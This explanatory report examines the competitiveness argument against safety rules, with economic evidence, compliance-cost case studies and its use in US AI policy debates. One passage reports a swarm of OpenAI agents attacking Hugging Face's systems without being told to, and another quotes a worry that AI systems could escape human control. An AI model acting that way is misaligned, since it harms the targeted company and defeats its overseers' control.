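# "Foreign rivals will win": how industries have used national competitiveness against safety rules, and what the record says about AI

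## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

The competitiveness argument is the claim that a safety rule will let foreign rivals win, so government should weaken, delay or drop the rule. A safety rule here means any legal duty meant to prevent harm to health, the environment, the financial system or public security. Businesses have made the argument since the first big environmental laws of the 1970s. Stewart surveyed the American debate of the time in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* (1993) and found that industry repeatedly raised the argument against stricter standards. Chemical makers, energy companies, banks and cigarette makers have all made versions of it, and AI companies and American officials now make it about China.

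In short, the argument is that domestic companies would have to obey a safety rule and their foreign rivals would not, so the rivals would win. It combines five claims, which are easier to check separately.

1. Cost. The rule imposes a real compliance cost, meaning money that a company spends, or time that it loses, in order to obey.
2. Unbound rivals. Competitors abroad face no similar rule.
3. Lost ground. The cost is large enough for those competitors to take sales, investment or a technical lead.
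4. National harm. What the country loses in this way outweighs the harm that the rule would prevent.
5. No better remedy. Only a weaker rule would solve the problem. A treaty, a slower phase-in or a subsidy would not, and neither would a border measure (a charge or standard on imports, so that foreign producers bear a similar cost).

The conclusion follows only if all five links hold. The rule must impose a cost that rivals don't also bear, and that cost must be large enough to make customers switch suppliers or companies move factories. The rule must then cause more harm than it prevents. Finally, there must be no subsidy or treaty that would repair the damage and let the country keep both the rule and the industry. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance.

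Stewart thought that strict American rules threatened American industry, possibly by more than the studies of the day had found, since those studies left out delay, legal uncertainty and the innovations that firms never attempted. But he opposed a wholesale retreat from the rules. He wanted cheaper ways of reaching the same environmental goals, and international agreement on some standards. In *Effects of Environmental Regulations on Trade and Competitiveness*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1992) listed further remedies: negotiating with other countries to raise their standards, supporting research, and giving firms technical help. It expected only limited results from import duties.

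Speakers most often leave out the step of showing that a rule would harm the nation as a whole. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, cite an estimate that the health benefits of the US Clean Air Act were about a hundred times its employment costs. A forecast of job losses under that law could therefore have been accurate and still have been a poor reason to drop it.

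### Three kinds of rival

"Rival" can mean an exporter in the same market, a country to which business can move, or a military adversary. Evidence about one kind of rival is of little use for judging claims about the others.

For an exporter, the effect of a rule depends largely on whether it governs a product or the process that makes it. A limit on pesticide residues in food also applies to imports, so foreign growers must comply to sell their food. Such rules can even favour domestic firms. Stewart mentions German producers who complained that Denmark's container-recycling rules put them at a disadvantage against Danish brewers. But a limit on what factories may discharge into a river applies only to domestic factories, so their foreign competitors avoid the cost. A border measure could even out prices in the home market, though Stewart thought most such measures were illegal under the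 trade law of 1993, and they do not help a company selling in third countries.

Relocation is the movement of production, investment or business to a country with weaker rules. The company that moves may be unharmed, but the country it leaves loses jobs and tax revenue. If the rule concerns the climate, a factory that moves may take its emissions with it. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions abroad carbon leakage, and it defeats part of the rule's purpose. The threat of relocation depends on how easily the business can move. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995) point out in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* that no environmental rule can induce anyone to move a farm or a commercial forest to another country.

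Economists have usable but imperfect measures for exporters and for relocation. Jaffe and colleagues group them into changes in the net exports of heavily regulated goods, changes in each country's share of world production, and changes in where firms invest. There is no comparable measure for a military adversary. A country fears losing power to an adversary, and power is relative, so even a change that makes everyone richer can look like a defeat if the adversary gains more.

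In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) sets out three premises that must all hold for the AI version of the argument: safety rules must slow developers enough to matter, a burst of unregulated speed must produce a lasting lead, and getting there first must add more to security than hasty deployment takes away. These match cost, lost ground and national harm, but Abiri usefully adds that the lead must last, since a lead that a rival can close within months hardly justifies a permanent sacrifice. The test also needs two conditions that are not among Abiri's premises, unbound rivals and no better remedy, because adversaries may have rules of their own and sometimes sign treaties.

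### A firm's loss and a nation's loss

A rule that reduces a company's sales abroad may not leave the country worse off. The best-known discussion of this question is the economist Paul Krugman's essay *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994), which attacks the habit of talking about countries as if they were corporations. A corporation goes out of business if it cannot pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders, but a country does not. Countries also don't compete the way Coca-Cola and Pepsi do. Pepsi's workers buy almost none of Coke's output, so one company's success tends to come at the other's expense. The big industrial countries, however, are each other's main customers and suppliers, so a thriving neighbour offers a larger market and better or cheaper goods.

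Krugman granted that trade could in principle drag a country down, and he checked whether it had done so in the United States. He compared two official measures of American output per hour worked. Real gross national product (GNP) measures what the country produces. "Command" GNP values exports by the imports they can buy, so it measures what the country can buy with what it produces. If foreign competition were hurting living standards, command GNP should grow noticeably more slowly than real GNP. From 1959 to 1973, real GNP per hour grew by 1.85% a year and command GNP per hour by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, when living standards stagnated, the rates were 0.73% and 0.65%. Growth in purchasing power had fallen sharply, but slower growth in domestic productivity accounted for 91% of the fall. Exports were then only about 10% of the American economy.

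The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2011), a Washington think tank, replied that a country that refuses to believe it is in a race is sure to lose. It cited its own ranking, in which the United States came last of 40 countries and regions for recent improvement in innovation competitiveness. But a ranking only compares countries and regions with one another, so it cannot show that Americans were poorer because others had improved faster.

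Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had a better reply. In *Radical Change—Is What Is Needed*, Draghi (2024) said that other powers no longer play by the rules, and that the worst of their policies aim to make Europe permanently dependent on them. Such dependence is a real loss that peacetime income figures do not measure. Draghi also warned that some energy-intensive plants would close or leave Europe. But he listed cheaper energy and, in some cases, massive subsidies among their foreign rivals' advantages, along with lighter regulation, so weakening a rule would address only one of the three.

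Krugman's figures stop in 1990, before China became a major exporter, and they concern living standards. He acknowledged that countries compete for "status and power". His essay therefore weakens loose claims about exporters and relocation much more than it weakens claims about a military adversary.

An industry's loss can also harm the nation through ordinary economic routes, and Jaffe and colleagues name several. Falling exports can weaken the currency and make imports more expensive. Workers with little education may not find comparable jobs. Shrinking capacity in steel or oil refining may endanger economic security. Even an economic shift that does no lasting damage imposes costs while it happens, which can take years. An argument that moves from a company's loss to the country's without identifying such a route leaves out the link that others could check.

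### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative. An industry exports $10 billion of goods a year. A new rule costs it 2% of the value of its production, and the companies pass the whole cost into their prices, which rise by 2%. Export sales fall by 3% for each 1% rise in price. So:

fall in exports = 2% (cost) × 1 (share passed into prices) × 3 (response of buyers) = about 6%

The industry loses about $600 million of exports. The threefold response is an assumption, but the 2% is realistic. Jaffe and colleagues cite an official estimate that environmental compliance averaged about 2% of production costs across American industry, and more in chemicals, oil refining, basic metals and electricity.

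If the cost estimated before the rule took effect was ten times too high, the actual cost is 0.2%. Prices then rise by 0.2%, exports fall by 0.6%, and the loss is $60 million. Because the formula only multiplies, the forecast of lost trade is also ten times too high. Compliance costs have often been overestimated in advance. A predicted 6% fall in exports might persuade a legislature, but a 0.6% fall would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of exchange rates.

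If foreign producers face a rule that costs them 1.5%, the home industry's prices rise by only about 0.5% relative to theirs, and its exports fall by 1.5%. If home companies absorb the cost instead of raising prices, exports hold up but profits fall. A company that earns 10% on sales loses a fifth of its profit to a 2% cost, and may start to consider a cheaper site abroad. To estimate the effect on the nation, suppose exports are 10% of the economy, as in Krugman's United States, and this industry supplies a twentieth of them. The 6% fall in its exports then equals 0.03% of national output. That figure leaves out any home sales lost to imports, and what the displaced workers and capital produce once they find other uses.

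### True claims and strategic claims

Whether a claim was true is a separate question from whether it was strategic. A claim is strategic if the speaker makes it because it serves their interests and would make it whether or not it were true. The answers to the two questions combine in four ways, shown here with an imaginary steelmaker.

| | Strategic | Not strategic |
|---|---|---|
| True | It opposes every rule, and this one does send orders abroad. | It has accepted other rules, warns about this one, and loses the orders. |
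| False | It opposes every rule, and the orders stay. | It honestly miscalculates, and the orders stay. |

Honest error is more common than cynics suppose. Krugman gives the example of the economist Lester Thurow, who blamed trade deficits for a 6% fall in American real wages. Thurow said the deficits had pushed a million people out of manufacturing and into service jobs, and that manufacturing paid 30% more. But the country had well over 100 million workers. Even if each of the million had lost 30% of their pay, the average wage would have fallen by less than 0.3%, about a twentieth of the fall Thurow set out to explain. Krugman guessed that such writers wanted so much to believe in international competition that they felt no urge to check, and he did not accuse them of lying.

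Groups can also have strategic reasons to play down the effect of rules on competitiveness. Stewart noticed that export-oriented businesses did this with environmental rules, perhaps because they feared that alarm about competitiveness would lead to tariffs. Some environmental groups denied that industry was moving abroad, perhaps because admitting it might weaken the rules.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage claiming that the supposed US–China AI race began as a fiction and that many of its promoters stand to gain from the story. That gain is a good reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Whether such a claim is true depends on what happened after the rule. To judge whether it was strategic, one looks at conduct, such as whether the company told its investors the same thing or made the same prediction about cheap and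 expensive rules alike. How much a listener should discount the claim is a separate question.

### Verdicts, and claims that nobody can test

This report uses four verdicts for the historical cases. The verdicts apply only to the prediction that a rule will impose costs, that foreign rivals will not be bound by it, and that the industry will lose ground to them. The argument also holds that this loss would harm the nation and that no better remedy exists. Judging those two claims involves weighing one good against another, so the argument can fail even when the prediction is rated "true".

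- True: the rule took effect, and rivals gained roughly as much as the speaker predicted, because of the rule.
- Partly true: rivals gained, but by much less than predicted, or in fewer industries, or mainly for other reasons.
- False: the rule took effect, and researchers who could have detected the predicted loss did not find it.
- Never tested: the rule did not take effect in the form that the speaker warned about.

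Broad claims are easily judged "partly true". In a later review with the same title as their first, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) found that environmental rules can have measurable adverse effects on trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, chiefly in a small group of polluting, energy-hungry industries, and that these effects are small compared with general trends. A steel company and an economy-wide lobby could therefore make the same prediction and deserve different verdicts.

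The argument is hard to test even when a rule is in force. In the ideal test that Jaffe and colleagues describe, researchers would impose the rule, hold wages and exchange rates constant, and measure the change in net exports. Nobody can do this, so researchers compare firms, industries or places that face stricter and looser rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014) note that where no such differences exist, researchers cannot see what would have happened otherwise.

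When a warning about foreign rivals stops a rule, nobody can check the warning against what happens under that rule. If the industry then prospers, its lobbyists can say that dropping the rule saved it, and if it declines, they can say that the rule would have made things worse. Weakening the rule creates a similar problem, because the results of a weaker rule are poor evidence about the strict one.

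Claims that stop a rule usually go untested, which distorts any base rate, the share of past claims that proved true. Imagine 100 claims, of which 40 stop the rule. Of the 60 that researchers can test, 15 prove true, a rate of 25%. The true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 55%, depending on the 40 untested claims. If legislators tend to give way when a warning is well founded, 25% is too low. If they give way to whoever lobbies hardest, it may be about right or too high. Researchers can recover some of the missing evidence when another country adopts the rule that the first one dropped, or when the same legislature passes it later.

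Claims about a military adversary are also hard to test because the adversary can hear them and react. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that talk of a race could push China to join one it has not yet entered. The claim that the rival is unbound would then come true partly because people had repeated it, and anyone who later found China racing could not tell whether the claim had been true when it was first made.

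## How AI companies and officials have used the argument

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, voiced those fears at a US Senate hearing about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". If Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", who had different rules.

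Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the claim from there to the spring of 2026. Transformer is an AI policy publication whose main funder has close links to the AI company Anthropic. The article is openly critical of most of the people it quotes, but their statements are public, and they rely on different steps of the argument.

| When | Who | Rule opposed | Links asserted |
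|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Limits on uses such as facial recognition | Unbound rivals, lost ground |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | None (it wanted spending and export controls) | Lost ground |
| 2024 | Campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz | California's safety-testing bill, SB 1047 | Lost ground |
| January 2025 | David Sacks, White House | President Biden's executive order on AI | Cost, unbound rivals |
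| March 2025 | OpenAI | State AI laws, copyright limits | Lost ground, national harm |
| March 2025 | Google | State AI laws, some export controls | Cost |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, funded by Meta | State AI laws | Cost, lost ground |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future | Policies that help China overtake | Lost ground |
| June 2026 | David Sacks | "Overregulation" | Lost ground |
| September 2026 | Michael Kratsios, White House | New AI rules in G20 countries | None directly (he said existing law was enough) |
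| September 2026 | Donald Trump | A coordinated slowdown | Lost ground, national harm |

### Bills, submissions and campaign money

Some of the first people to warn about China wanted the government to do more. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. Its members asked for more research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking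 equipment.

In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the argument against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made companies test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. Transformer calls the bill the first American proposal to require this. The firm paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that the greatest single risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. On that view, a safety rule that slows American companies increases the greatest risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but signed a lighter law on frontier models, SB 53, the next year.

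David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", gave the clearest statement of the argument that safety rules bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. In January 2025 he said that Biden's executive order on AI, which had made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Trump had revoked the order that month, on the day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The day after the revocation, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

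In March 2025 companies sent the White House their proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and tied every request to the rivalry. It cited the need to beat China in arguing for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, relief from state AI laws and looser copyright limits on training data. Copyright is not a safety rule, but the reasoning has the same form. Google wrote more about the harm from regulation, complaining that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to how misguided rules affect national competitiveness. It also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

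The main fight that year was over state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year block on enforcing most of them, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". A single federal law would also have addressed his complaint about fifty different sets of rules, but the proposed block included no federal law to replace the state ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the block publicly. At the end of the year Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states continued to legislate.

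The companies also prepared for the 2026 elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and one for candidates in other states.

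### The request to the G20

By September 2026 American officials were also asking other governments to limit AI regulation. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, presented the "Carolina Principles" to ministers in North Carolina on 1 September. Governments that signed would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". A White House official said the United States would also press them not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

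Kratsios said that policymakers should stop treating each new technology as a new kind of problem. He did not base this argument on China, at least in the remarks that Reuters quoted. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a competitive motive. He said that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had become much more capable, and that this had made the administration more eager to keep other countries using American technology.

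Kratsios's request is an odd use of the competitiveness argument, because the usual complaint is that foreigners have no rules, and he was asking them not to make any. It makes more sense for companies that sell everywhere, since a European or Canadian rule costs an American developer money too. The G20 members endorsed a set of principles within two days, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). China had reportedly signed up, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. At the meeting, Elon Musk criticised the European Union's rules for holding back progress, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the governments to set up safety testing.

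### What senators heard

The argument also reached legislators through expert testimony. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then used thematic analysis, grouping passages by the idea they expressed, to look for beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

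Three beliefs recurred. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, and the second was that nobody can stop it. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies are building a technology that carries the country's values and interests. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to weigh national security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy. Leach also found that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would stall it.

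Unlike the rest, including Sacks, who presented China as a country that would not restrict its companies, one witness presented it as a country that restricted them too much. Rijul Gupta, the head of the company DeepMedia, contrasted China's "state-driven" approach to technology with a European approach based on rights and an American one based on markets, and he warned senators not to adopt the regulations that China had put in place.

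The study shows which ideas circulated but not how common they were, because Leach gives examples and no counts. It also cannot show that witnesses persuaded anyone, since Coons may have held his view before the hearings began. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry and says ten of sixteen were, but the paper's own list has 21 people, and only eight are labelled simply "tech industry". Others are academics whom Leach counts partly as industry, such as Yoshua Bengio, or former employees who came to criticise the companies.

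### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In June 2026, Sacks warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could hand China the lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic asked for rules that would slow his own industry (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help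 from their governments. Third, democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed a coordinated slowdown the same day. Trump answered on Sunday 13 September, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). He also made a separate claim, blaming "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". If the dangers are imaginary, a safety rule prevents nothing, and even a small loss to China is reason enough to reject it.

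Trump later called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The writer Elliot Leavy took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). But China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry had reason to object, because Amodei had also asked Washington in the essay to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them.

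The White House cooperated with China on one point, setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the hotline and called for more legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models. He rejected a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, highlights the most far-reaching part, which would let the government block a training run inside a company before there is any product to sell. Amodei also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, the opposite of what OpenAI and Google had requested in 2025.

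OpenAI's leaders published their own essay within hours. They too called for limits on how capable AI becomes, and disclosed that the company had paused training of its most capable models in September. But they proposed no role for government or means of enforcement. By the end of 2026, the two companies agreed that slowing down could be right but disagreed about whether a law should require it.

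### The same premise, for and against export controls

Export controls are also safety rules, because their purpose is national security. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. People who agree that America must beat China have argued about these controls ever since.

Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips. Semafor reported that in January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He listed chip controls and transparency rules as ways to do this. Chips are scarce and hard to make, so withholding them should slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones.

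Nvidia, which makes the chips, has used the competitiveness argument against the controls, calling them "misguided" and saying that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, its chief executive began from the premise that "America must win the global AI competition" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said the country does best when the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that America gets the best chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. Sacks had defended sales to China on the more specific ground that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

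The committee's senior members drew the opposite conclusion from the same concern. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed ..." (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said his company had followed the law.

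Much of the split comes from two different ideas of the race. Many of Biden's officials thought that AGI might be close and that whoever built it first could gain lasting dominance. On that view, China is a military adversary, and every chip it receives helps it catch up. Several of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of its imminent arrival "a distraction". For them winning means that, in Sacks's words, "the world runs on the American technology stack", so China is mainly a rival exporter, and losing a chip sale means losing market position. The two camps also disagree about whether a shortage of chips would hold Chinese developers back or produce a Chinese competitor to Nvidia.

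Each company's view suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the Chinese coverage that Stan describes. Karpf (2026) similarly notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man proposing the slowdown runs the company that is currently ahead.

### The argument as its sincere holders put it

The most careful version of the argument concerns a military adversary, and it does not treat every safety rule as a defeat. It starts from the observation that developers now use AI to help build its successors. The leading developer may therefore pull further ahead, and a lead of a few months could become a large difference in power.

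*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. He says projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning that their systems might escape human control. If they avoided that, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. By this reasoning, a rule that put China in front would fail even as a safety measure, because developers who took fewer precautions would control the same dangerous technology, and democracies would face an adversary they could not resist.

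It follows that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they are ahead. A rule that delays American companies by more than their lead lets China pass. Bauschard accepts that America cannot stop alone, but says that someone must first specify what the lead is in, since a country may be ahead in frontier models and behind in robotics or in making drones. Like Abiri, he also asks whether the lead would last.

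The size of America's lead over China also explains why Amodei asks for rules and treats China as a rival in the same essay. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If Sacks is right that the lead is six to nine months, America cannot slow down for that long alone without falling behind. The rest of the time has to come from a longer lead, which the export controls are meant to provide, or from an agreement under which China slows down too.

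## Predicted and actual costs of complying with safety rules

The competitiveness argument begins with a claim about what a rule will cost, usually based on a forecast made before the rule takes effect. Many workplace and environmental rules have been in force long enough for researchers to compare their forecast and actual costs.

### The vinyl chloride limit of 1974

Chemical companies use vinyl chloride gas to make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable covers. In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that affects no more than 20 to 30 people a year. Further reports soon brought the industry's total to 13 deaths. The legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was then 500 parts per million (ppm). In April, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the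 federal workplace safety agency, cut it to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. An industry-funded study then found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm, and in October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

The Manufacturing Chemists' Association said in March that any vinyl chloride limit below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". The Society of the Plastics Industry said none of its members could operate under the standard that government scientists wanted, and a representative of Hooker Chemical predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs. All three statements come from *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a page on the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects failed business forecasts.

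Foster D. Snell, a consultancy working for the Labor Department, was nearly as gloomy. After visiting plants, its staff concluded that engineering could not bring average exposure in PVC factories below 10 to 15 ppm. They expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise from 7.41 cents a pound to 7.69 cents under a limit of 2 to 5 ppm, but to 12.71 cents, a 72% increase, if the law allowed no detectable gas. Paying that much more for their raw material would have badly hurt American PVC makers against any foreign competitor without a similar limit.

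The industry predicted ruin, but foreign competition was in the background at most. *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit's decision on the manufacturers' challenge to the rule, lists their five main claims, including that the medical evidence was too weak and that nobody could meet the limit. None of the five concerned foreign rivals. The judges rejected the prediction of ruin, telling the companies that they "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". Goodrich had already cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months.

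The companies complied in about 18 months, although the rule had allowed up to seven years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review of eight workplace rules for Congress. They sealed leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated manual work. OSHA had expected these changes, but not a new "stripping" process that came on the market within a year and both improved the production of PVC resin and reduced exposure. Where engineering fell short, the rule let companies give workers respirators. Some workers needed them at first. Devlin (1975), reporting on ten plants that August, found some workers' exposures still above 1 ppm.

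The most credible forecast, from OSHA's technical consultant, put the total cost at about $1 billion, including new equipment, running costs and the replacement of lost capacity. A later survey of the companies, which had no obvious reason to understate their spending, found that they had spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast. Production capacity fell modestly, and the Office of Technology Assessment found little sign of strained finances or unfilled orders.

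Around the time of the rule, American factories made 5.4 billion pounds of PVC a year. The Vinyl Institute's *Vinyl Industry Top-line Facts* (2019) puts annual production at 15 billion pounds, a third of it exported. These figures are hard to reconcile with the liquidation of an industry, but they don't show that compliance was free, because demand for plastic pipe might have grown as much without the rule.

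### What later studies found

The Office of Technology Assessment deliberately chose many controversial rules for its review, and the vinyl chloride rule was one of the most controversial. The table shows how much the results varied across the five health rules in the review. All the forecasts in it come from OSHA or its consultant, not from the industries.

| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
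|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974: makers of the gas and of PVC | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978: textile mills | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978: smelters that recycle lead | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984: hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more |
| Formaldehyde, 1987: metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |

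The cotton dust rule was cheap to comply with partly because of foreign competition. Textile companies were losing ground to producers abroad, so they replaced their old machines with faster ones. The new machines also produced less dust, which brought the mills much of the way to meeting the dust limit. Lead smelters also spent little, but that was because they did not do what the rule required. They relied on respirators and hygiene, and in 1994 lead levels in the air at most plants still exceeded even the older, looser limit.

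Several researchers have reviewed groups of cases like these. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011), by an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compares these reviews and finds that forecasts were more often too high than too low in each one. But some reviews tested industry's forecasts and others tested regulators' forecasts, and industry has a much stronger motive to exaggerate.

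In 1980 the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared industry and EPA forecasts of investment in pollution control with actual investment under five rules of the 1970s. Industry's forecasts were too high in four cases and the EPA's in three. In 1997 Hart Hodges examined forecasts for twelve environmental and workplace rules, concentrating on those made by industry. All twelve were too high, and eleven were more than double the later figure. However, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) points out that in some of Hodges's comparisons the later figure was another forecast, not actual spending.

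Harrington and his co-authors studied only government agencies' forecasts. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's own range of error, or within 25% of the forecast if it was a single figure. Their 1999 draft covers 25 rules. The published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28 and has slightly different counts. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembled a larger sample in 2005, including nine cases from Harrington and his colleagues. Oosterhuis and colleagues studied five EU environmental laws in 2006 and found that four forecasts were at least twice the actual cost.

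| Review | Whose forecasts | Cases | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 draft | Regulators | 25 | 12 | 5 | 2 (6 unclear) |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Regulators | 28 | 14 | – | 3 |
| OMB, 2005 | Regulators | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 | Not separated | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

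The counts from Harrington and colleagues concern the total cost of each rule. EPA and OSHA forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. The two measures can differ because total cost also depends on how much work is needed. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. If only 50 need new equipment, the total is $10 million. The forecast total was twice the actual total, even though the forecast cost per factory was correct for those that needed equipment.

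Regulators and industry could make very different cost forecasts for the same rule. In 1994 California's air agency expected its low-emission standard to add $114 to the cost of a car, while the industry expected $788. The agency's own survey in 1998 put the actual cost at $83. The agency's forecast was about 1.4 times that amount, and the industry's was more than nine times.

Campaigners have collected many more examples, but some do not compare like with like. *Cry Wolf*, a report by ChemSec, an environmental group that wants stricter chemical rules, contrasts carmakers' forecast that catalytic converters would cost £400–600 per car with an actual price of £30–50. But the lower figure is only what retailers paid for the converter, and ChemSec acknowledges that there were other costs. For the American limits on sulphur dioxide from power stations, environmentalists often compared an early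 industry forecast of $1,500 a ton with permits that later sold for about $150. Harrington and colleagues cite an economist who thought the right comparison was $250 with $125. They also judged the official forecast of total cost for the programme's first phase to be accurate.

### Could unbiased forecasts produce the same record?

A forecaster is unbiased if the errors average out to zero over many cases. Most forecasts by regulators exceed the actual cost, and the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is well above one, but Simpson showed that neither fact proves regulators are biased.

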